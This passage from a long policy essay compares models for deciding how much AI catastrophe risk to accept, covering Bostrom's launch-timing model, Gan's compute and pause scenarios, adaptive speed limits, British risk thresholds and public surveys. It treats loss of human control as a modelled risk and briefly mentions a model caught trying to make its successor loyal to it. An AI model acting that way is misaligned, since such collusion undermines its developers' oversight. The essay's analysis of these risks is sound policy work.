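The same value of life can guide how much to spend on making AI safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. In an earlier draft, he points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

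A risk can therefore be small enough to accept and still be worth reducing first. Jones says in his 2023 paper that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further and only then apply his test. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model includes progress on safety during a pause. The original code sometimes missed the best answer, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing first is better in some settings.

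### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

Longer life is also central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, so his sympathy for developing AI quickly surprised some readers. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and those deaths continue during any delay.

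He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On average, he assumes, they have 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and people live for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching now increases life expectancy if:

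(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety work is reducing the risk. Let *P* be the current probability of disaster and *r* the rate at which it falls. Another year's wait lowers the risk by about *rP*. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and they lose the long life that a successful launch would have brought them. In his basic model, the gain and loss from waiting balance when:

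rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Here m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). People should therefore launch once *P* has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which gives the second column below.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
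| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's basic model, safety work cuts the remaining risk by a percentage each year, so a 10% cut takes a 50% risk down to 45%. The best wait is short when safety work is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, but it can also be short when the work is slow, because people would die waiting for very little improvement. With a 1% yearly cut and a 50% risk of killing everyone, the model's best choice is to launch immediately. Discounting future years by 3% changes this to a 29-year wait.

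In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The resulting strategy is to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Longer pauses make sense if the death rate falls for other reasons. In one scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine has already brought the death rate down to 1/1,400. There is therefore less reason to hurry towards a dangerous AI system if weaker ones can cure the main diseases.

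### Does it matter that the analysis leaves out future people?

The surgery comparison is incomplete because a patient who dies leaves other people behind, whereas a superintelligence that kills everyone also prevents future generations from being born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out those generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. Häggström cares about future generations himself, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support that guess, and Bostrom has none to support the opposite view.

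Jan Kulveit makes a related objection in a discussion below the online version of Bostrom's paper. He argues that a sum of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Another commenter points out that the same reasoning could have justified earlier generations in gambling humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replies that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated view, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He adds that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He also argues that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel.

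The reply reasonably defends the exercise. It also means nobody should use the 97% figure as a policy limit, and the paper states that it doesn't support any particular policy. The argument about families doesn't answer Häggström, because it covers only relatives who are already alive.

The effect of the omission is clearer if the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Suppose that other risk is 0.1% a year, an invented figure. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting is worthwhile for about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. Under Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the AI risk is still 19%. His model favours an earlier launch because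 it counts the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay, but those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival.

Binder was surprised by how easily the dangers of waiting could make a catastrophic risk of a few percent a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is a reason to ask who will make the decision.

### Pricing safety in lost services

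*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who decides how much AI service customers can be asked to give up, then gets as much safety as possible within that limit. This approach avoids putting a value on extinction. One company initially divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable (50%), research that makes it safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). Over an 18-month "takeoff period", AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% probability that people permanently lose control of it.

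Giving up 11.5% of the services that customers would receive during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service, cuts that probability to 51%. At a constant rate, the same sacrifice would raise the safety share from 5% to about 15%, which would cut the probability only to 58%. The rest of the reduction comes from doing more of the safety work early, when it can protect against all the later danger and when computing power is less valuable to customers.

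Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, but each percentage point takes more. The last column is calculated from Gan's results.

| Services given up | Probability of catastrophe | Services given up for each point removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 34.5% | 34% | 1.3% |
| 69.1% | 21% | 2.7% |

These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. As in Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines, the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the effectiveness of safety research to match the group's guess at how far a more cautious approach would lower the risk, and assumes the starting shares. If the starting risk is 25%, the same 11.5% sacrifice cuts it to 14%. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. This is a strong assumption, because people might still be struggling to control such a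 system.

Gan's figures describe what a regulator could achieve under those assumptions, so they are closer to a list of available doses than to a trade-off contour. A 51% chance of losing control would still fail Jones's test in every row where γ is 2 or 3. Customers might be very willing to lose two months of service for that reduction and still not want to accept the remaining risk.

### The case against a common scale

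The $10 million value of a life describes how people treat small risks. It implies that someone would want about $10,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Few people would accept $10 million to die for certain, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Jones still uses the $10 million figure to set the value of being alive in his utility function, though he doesn't just multiply it by the world's population.

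He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, because humanity could rebuild after losing a tenth of its people, and that their view would lead to lower limits on risk.

The answers also depend too heavily on the models' assumptions to be used directly as limits. In Jones's first model, doubling an invented risk changes the advice from running the AI for 40 years to never turning it on. A company that wanted to go ahead could assume a γ near 1, or a large enough gain in lifespan, and report that it had weighed the benefits against the risks.

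Counting future people can make this worse. Suppose that without superintelligence, a population of today's size would survive for another *F* years. Future lives then add *F* years for each person now alive, and Bostrom's condition becomes:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + kF) > 40 + F

The number *k* is the factor by which superintelligence multiplies the total years that future people live. If superintelligence only helps people alive today, *k* is 1. If it doubles the total for future people, *k* is 2.

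| Years humanity would otherwise survive | Largest acceptable risk if only people now alive gain | If future years of life also double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 50% |

Future people dominate the sum in both columns, but the acceptable risk differs greatly between them. Jones finds the same split. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

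Which column applies therefore depends largely on whether future generations could get the benefits without anyone taking the risk now. If a slower, safer path would also lead to long lives, people living over the next million years would gain very little from rushing, and the first column applies better. The second column applies if refusing the risk means that humanity never gets the benefits. That seems harder to believe, although Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent.

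Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. This implies at least ten quadrillion future lives. With a valuation this extreme, curing every disease for people alive today would not justify even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction.

### A ceiling has a price too

A regulator who responds to these problems by setting a fixed ceiling on risk, instead of weighing benefits, still decides how much benefit to give up for safety, even if no one writes the figure down. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who insists on a 34% limit when 51% was available makes customers give up another 1.3% of their services for each percentage point of risk removed. By not lowering the limit to 21%, the regulator also decides that removing a further point of risk is not worth giving up 2.7% of services.

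Jones's first model can estimate how much growth would justify the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. One company at that limit would add about 12% risk a year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, consumption per person would have to double every year to justify that risk. If AI brought 10% growth instead, a regulator who accepted the full 12% annual risk for that growth alone would be valuing a year of life at about $33,000, compared with the usual $250,000. The limit also reflects the value of staying ahead of China, which this calculation leaves out. But anyone who supports the limit should be able to explain what justifies the rest of the risk.

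A fixed ceiling also trades risk against benefit at a different rate for each project. It would allow a 0.9% monthly risk for a slightly better chatbot but forbid a 1.1% monthly risk for a cure for cancer. That is hard to defend if the regulator can estimate the benefits well. But if the estimates come mostly from companies that want to go ahead, it may be sensible to ignore them above a certain level of risk, so that no forecast of future cures can raise the limit.

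## Can every step be acceptable and the whole programme still be too risky?

A company can stay under a monthly risk ceiling every month and still build up a large total risk. Suppose it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *n* months is 0.99^*n*, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Months at the 1% limit | One company | Three companies |
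|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 30% |
| 18 | 17% | 42% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |

The AI Futures Project got its 1% example by guessing the total risk of an AI takeover under strict regulation, about 40%, and spreading it over three companies. This gives each company about 1% a month if the dangerous period lasts about 17 months. But the regulation is meant to slow companies down, and if the period lasted 30 months, the average would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. The group also expects less risk early on, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average.

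These totals assume that each month carries an independent 1% risk. If the 1% mostly reflects doubt about one fact, such as whether a company's safety method works at all, each month without an accident should lower the estimate for the next, and the total grows more slowly.

### Why the best next step doesn't limit the total

A benefit-risk rule has the same problem. The regulator in the earlier invented example accepts one percentage point of risk for 20 units of benefit. If every new model brings 30 units for one point, every step passes. The total risk exceeds 10% after 11 steps and reaches 26% after 30, but the test for the thirty-first step is the same as for the first.

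Someone who only wants to maximise expected value might accept a series of thirty gambles if each is worth taking, provided the regulator counts everything at stake each time. The stakes grow as the benefits accumulate. In Jones's model, people have more to lose as they get richer, so they should accept less risk for the same growth. A fixed exchange rate between benefit and risk misses this. Each assessment must also include the step's effects on later steps, for instance by giving rivals a better model to copy. The AI Futures Project warns that "myopic" risk assessments have trouble accounting for such effects. A regulator who would refuse a single gamble with a 26% risk has good reason to distrust a rule that accepts the same total risk for the same total benefit over thirty steps.

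EffTox also chooses the dose for one cohort at a time, without counting the harm so far. It avoids part of the problem because a trial has only a few doses, a fixed maximum size and a rule for stopping early. Matchpoint could not have harmed more than 30 people, however poor the dose choices were. Each cohort also had different patients, so a patient in the tenth did not carry the risks of the first nine.

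In AI scaling, everyone bears the risk of every step, and there is no known top dose or last cohort. A regulator could copy a clinical trial's fixed size by approving a set number of steps and then requiring a new decision. The trial's stopping rule is harder to copy because it depends on counting injuries.

### Does slowing down help?

Slowing down has opposite effects on two kinds of risk that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from being in a situation and grows with time, like the risk of an asteroid strike. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation. For AI, Gan describes state risk as the danger of having a model in use, since it keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone misuse it. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model, however quickly the company does so.

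In Gan's model of ceilings and deadlines, the hazard at any moment is:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*)

The state hazard is a rate per month, the step hazard is a rate per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If a company halves its speed, it spends twice as long at each level, so the state risk doubles. The step risk per month halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. Without new safety knowledge, going slower increases the total risk.

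An invented example shows how much depends on safety research. A company moves up ten levels of capability. Each new level adds a step hazard of 1%, and each month adds a state hazard of 0.2%.

| | One month per level | Three months per level |
|---|---|---|
| No progress on safety | 11.3% | 14.8% |
| Safety research halves both hazards every ten months | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Gan finds the same pattern in a more detailed scenario. Limits on computing power that stretch development from 18 months to 30 raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company's computing power keeps growing while it waits and it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that rushing does not make each step more dangerous, and Gan accepts that it might.

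State risk also makes it unsafe to stop development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and making society rich enough to spend more on safety. The rate of development that minimises risk is then usually above zero and may be high. A 2024 version of the paper allows for exceptions, including extreme policy failures. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, however, he judged the state risk of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. If he is right, faster progress avoids little state risk, and the case for slowing down depends on how much people learn in the extra time.

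### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite advice about that, mainly because they assume different sources of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), learning comes with time. The modelled economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether the disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

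In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

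If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. With faster growth, more of the benefit also lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. In either case, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and allow it in the others.

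Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that waiting may teach regulators very little. Some harms appear only when people use a technology widely, so an experiment may not show, for example, what a new social media algorithm does to a society. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes the regulator more likely to notice any harm before the second.

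Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Using it everywhere for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a regulator who could learn nothing from that use would refuse. But if the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology after one period, the second period adds a 65% chance of a benefit of 1 and no expected damage. The expected value over both periods is then −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60, so the regulator would approve the trial.

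Even if nobody can withdraw the technology, a small trial can be worthwhile when a full launch is not. Using it everywhere is then worth −0.10 over the two periods, but starting with about 46% of uses and expanding only if no harm appears is worth about +0.10.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best first-period adoption in Gans's model. An optimist here is a regulator who would adopt AI even without learning anything more.

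| | Regulators can withdraw AI | Regulators cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| They learn by waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

A drug trial belongs in the top left cell, because investigators learn from patients and can lower the dose. Many of AI's ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, may belong there too, and Gans mainly has those in mind. His argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently removes human control, because it would be too late to act once the harm appeared, although using AI models can still reveal warning signs. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can learn enough just by waiting also looks doubtful for AI models, whose faults often appear only when somebody builds and tests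 them.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. The technology is either good, so that society gains from more of it, or bad, so that more of it does more harm. Nobody knows which at the start. Evidence comes from scaling up, from the passage of time, or from both together, as when a side effect appears only after a large system has run for a while.

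The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager to go ahead than society should be, because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. The regulator must choose among taxes, fixed caps and more complicated rules without knowing what the firm will learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it ran the firm using only its own information. That plan becomes the firm's cap, which is set each period based on the evidence so far. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the cap and may not exceed it.

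They prove in their first theorem that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however much keener it is than society to proceed. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator planned. If the firm holds back, it has probably seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open in case bad news arrives later. A firm that worries too little about harm would not hold back unless society gained too.

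Suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good or a loss of 20 if it is bad, and the firm gets the full gain but bears only half the loss. If the technology has a 60% chance of being good, society expects to lose 2 and the firm expects to gain 2, so society needs the cap to stop the firm. Now suppose the firm's private tests lower that chance to 40%. The firm then expects to lose 2 and stops by itself, which spares society an expected loss of 8 even though the regulator never sees the tests.

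The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Some policies that add payments below the same cap give the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator could later do better by changing the payments. A firm that expected such changes might speed up or hold back just to influence them.

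The results also hold if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is harder at larger scales, so scaling slowly gives time for repairs as well as for learning.

The regulator's plan covers all the periods at once, so it accounts for the choices that each step closes off, unlike a rule that picks the best next step. But the theorems don't determine how much total risk the plan should allow. To write the plan, the regulator must judge how much society gains or loses at each level, which is the same judgement that physicians make when they draw a contour. The model also has only one firm and a cap that the regulator can always enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide. They also think that, with hindsight, the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people have learned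 a great deal from scaling since then and it hasn't caused significant harm.

### When a dose can come down but a capability cannot

EffTox does not allow a trial to skip untried doses, which limits how fast the dose can rise. This limit stays the same however good the last results were, while an adaptive limit could allow a larger step after strong evidence or no step after weak evidence.

The ban can be this simple because a mistake is mostly temporary. In Thall and colleagues' invented leukaemia trial, all three patients at dose 4 had toxicity, and the next cohort went back to dose 3. If doses could never come down, every later patient would have had to take dose 4 or higher. Investigators would want far more evidence before each increase, and it would be reckless to keep a dose available just because it had a 10% chance of being acceptably safe. They would also have a reason to wait even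 when the next dose looked slightly better, because staying at the lower dose would keep both doses available.

AI scaling is partly reversible. A company can stop serving a model or using it for research, and the AI Futures Project thinks a company should withdraw a model caught trying to make its successor loyal to it. But nobody can recall stolen or published copies, or take back a method that rivals have learned. A regulator could therefore allow something closer to a drug trial for reversible decisions, such as letting a model do research under supervision, and demand much stronger evidence before a company publishes a model's files.

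Withdrawal also requires an alternative. Gans suggests funding several different AI designs, even if one dominates the market, so that a safer one is ready if the leading design proves harmful. He points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons locked the industry into particular reactor designs.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

Governments that fear a rival will want to limit delay as well as risk. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than a year compared with development at full speed. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

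In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30. The hazard ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, which fits within the deadline. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

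This minimum leaves no computing power for building the model, so Gan also looks for a policy that would work in practice. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, that path then takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The company keeps both promises this way if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy works.

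| Policy | Productivity of safety research (assumed level = 1) | Probability of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, with some computing power for customers afterwards | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% understates the short-term sacrifice, because customers get no service until month 30. Under Jones's assumptions, an 8% risk of extinction would still be too high for any gain in wealth alone if γ is 2 or 3, though it would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

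The fall from 75% to 8% also depends on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stops working as capability rises, the policy needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. This is a serious weakness because methods that control today's models might fail on very different ones.

It also affects when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15%. By about month 16, even a short pause adds risk because the company is waiting with a dangerous model already running. The best time to start the pause moves to about month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even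 then, pausing at month 9 lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

The ceiling alone allows much more risk than these results suggest. Three companies that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% figure comes from a policy that stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

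Gan therefore suggests a budget for the total hazard. A 10% limit over 30 months would allow an average of about 0.35% a month for all the companies together, and they could take more risk in one month only by taking less in another. But at full speed, about three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a company could use up its budget just before finishing its most valuable model. The regulator would then have to stop the company just when the pressure to raise the limit was greatest.

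## Who could set the trade-off for AI, and how?

A patient who joins a cancer trial has agreed to take the drug, and the same patient may benefit from it or suffer its toxicity. Hall and colleagues note that patients enter these trials hoping the treatment will help them. An AI catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to the risk, including some who would have gained little from AI even if it had gone well.

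Requiring consent from everyone on Earth would let a single person block every scaling step. Blocking a step also affects people without their consent, since some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI might have brought sooner. Somebody therefore has to decide on behalf of people who disagree.

People would disagree about how much risk to accept even if they cared only about how long they live. Suppose that AI will either add 20 years to everyone's life or kill everyone now. A person with *L* years left gains life expectancy if the risk of death is below 20/(*L* + 20). For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the limit is 25%. For an 80-year-old with eight years left, it is 71%. In a trial, each could decide separately whether to take part, but a scaling step exposes both to the same risk.

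### Why developers may accept too much risk

At present, AI companies mostly set the trade-off themselves, usually without stating it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model gives a reason to expect them to accept too much risk even if they estimate it honestly. In the model, a developer's payoff is g(v), where v is the gain or loss to society. The function g is convex (it curves upwards) because the developer bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain.

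Suppose that a step brings society a gain of 1 if it goes well and a loss of 99 if it ends in catastrophe. Society gains on average if the probability of catastrophe, *q*, satisfies:

(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 99

This holds for any risk below 1%. A developer that gets the whole gain but bears a tenth of the loss replaces 99 with 9.9, and goes ahead at any risk below about 9.2%. The numbers are invented, but it follows from convexity that the developer accepts every gamble that benefits society on average and can also accept some that don't.

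An extinction would kill the company's executives too, but they have far more to gain than most people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. A company might still be more cautious than the model assumes, for example if it fears lawsuits over a product that would do more good than harm.

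The public seems reluctant to let developers set the trade-off. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How Britain limits imposed risks

Nuclear power stations also expose people to risks they haven't agreed to. In 1986 Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned British nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He thought "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and wanted the public, experts and Parliament to be able to respond to the guidelines.

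HSE now divides risks into three regions. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, explains what an operator must do in each. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), with more thorough evidence for larger risks. If the risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date standards and good practice may be enough.

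The boundaries come from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which describes how the regulator's inspectors evaluate risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and the limit for the public is 1 in 10,000. Risks below 1 in a million are broadly acceptable. The stricter limit for the public makes sense if consent matters, because workers chose the job and are paid for it.

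Like EffTox, HSE's approach sets a hard limit and allows a trade-off within it, but its limit is far lower than any yet proposed for AI. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for each company is about 11% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death would be more than a thousand times HSE's limit for the public.

HSE's figure can't be applied to AI unchanged. It limits each person's risk of death regardless of how many others die, so it gives no extra weight to human extinction, which is a reason for a stricter limit. A reason for a looser one is that AI might bring cures sooner than anything else would, whereas a country can get electricity without a particular power station.

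Publishing the limits did not end the argument about who should set them. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report to the prime minister, attributes high costs and delays partly to risk aversion in a system that punishes failure. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but not for unbuilt power stations has the opposite bias to a developer's. The taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* reports that the taskforce also proposed a commission whose tasks would include defining acceptable risk levels.

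Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* summarises the government's response, which included an expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework and a plan to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, national security and economic growth. In the middle region, operators can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes, and ministers promised to define that phrase in law. Forty years after Layfield's report, Britain has numerical limits but is still working out how to weigh cost against risk below them.

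### What do surveys show?

Layfield's principle requires somebody to find out what the public thinks. The survey that comes closest to measuring a contour covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026) paraphrases its questions in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Two of them set a specific probability of catastrophe against a benefit or a delay.

American polls mostly ask about speed and regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed likely voters in June, and Quinnipiac polled adults in September. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked people to weigh AI's potential benefits and risks "on balance".

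| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel | 933 Australians | Whether to accept a 1% catastrophic risk for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not |
| Noetel | The same | Whether to delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Whether to require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour, 9% against |
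| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | What AI companies should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | Whether the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 86% in favour |
| Lowy Institute | Australians | Whether AI's potential risks or benefits are greater | 64% risks, 34% benefits |

The first Australian question resembles the one EffTox's designers asked doctors about the highest toxicity they would accept if response were certain. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, so the median limit is about 1%, far below the limits implied by the economic and philosophical models. Under Bostrom's simple life-expectancy test, 20 more years of life would justify a risk of up to 33%, even without a solution to climate change. The respondents may have cared about their children or humanity's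 survival, or they may have doubted the benefit.

Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on the question. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. If everyone answered both questions, more than four in ten must have wanted that standard but did not refuse a 1% catastrophic risk. People struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, so a survey that also offered risks of 0.1% and 0.01% might produce a different contour.

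The American polls show support for a more cautious AI policy. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten respondents want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These answers don't show how much benefit people would give up to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

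The answers may also be less considered than they look. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Some of the 27% may think politicians can't do anything about the risk, but others probably hadn't thought much about it before the poll.

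Opinions also change quickly. The share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. In the United States, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. A contour based on one survey could soon become outdated, and might come to look like one party's position.

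### Experts and legislatures

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The European Union and 27 countries said they intended to define thresholds too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting these thresholds through discussion among several groups, with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. They consulted people from universities, industry, civil society and government on their draft. They also point out that a threshold for a model's capabilities can reflect an unstated view of how much risk is tolerable.

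Experts can explain what a catastrophe might involve and whether a proposed limit can be measured. But a computer scientist knows no better than anyone else how many cures would justify a 0.1% risk of extinction. Many of the leading experts also work for the companies that the limit would restrain.

A regulator could set the trade-off using the official value of a life, as Jones does, instead of asking people directly. This would treat AI consistently with other dangers, but that value comes from small risks to individuals, not from a risk to everyone at once.

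An elected legislature has the best claim to set the trade-off, because voters can remove it and its decisions bind every developer in the country. Its claim is weaker for AI than for a power station, because the risk extends beyond its voters. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American law would set the risk for billions of people who can't vote there. It would also set the risk for children and future generations, who can't vote in any country. An international agreement would do more to represent people in other countries than to represent children and future generations.

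A legislature also needs better evidence than opinion polls. It could commission a panel of randomly chosen citizens, give them time to question experts, and ask them to compare realistic pairs of benefit and risk. The Leeds team's experience with clinicians supports using realistic pairs. Hall and colleagues suggest rewording the questions so that the first contour lies within the range the trial would allow, instead of extending it from imaginary extremes.

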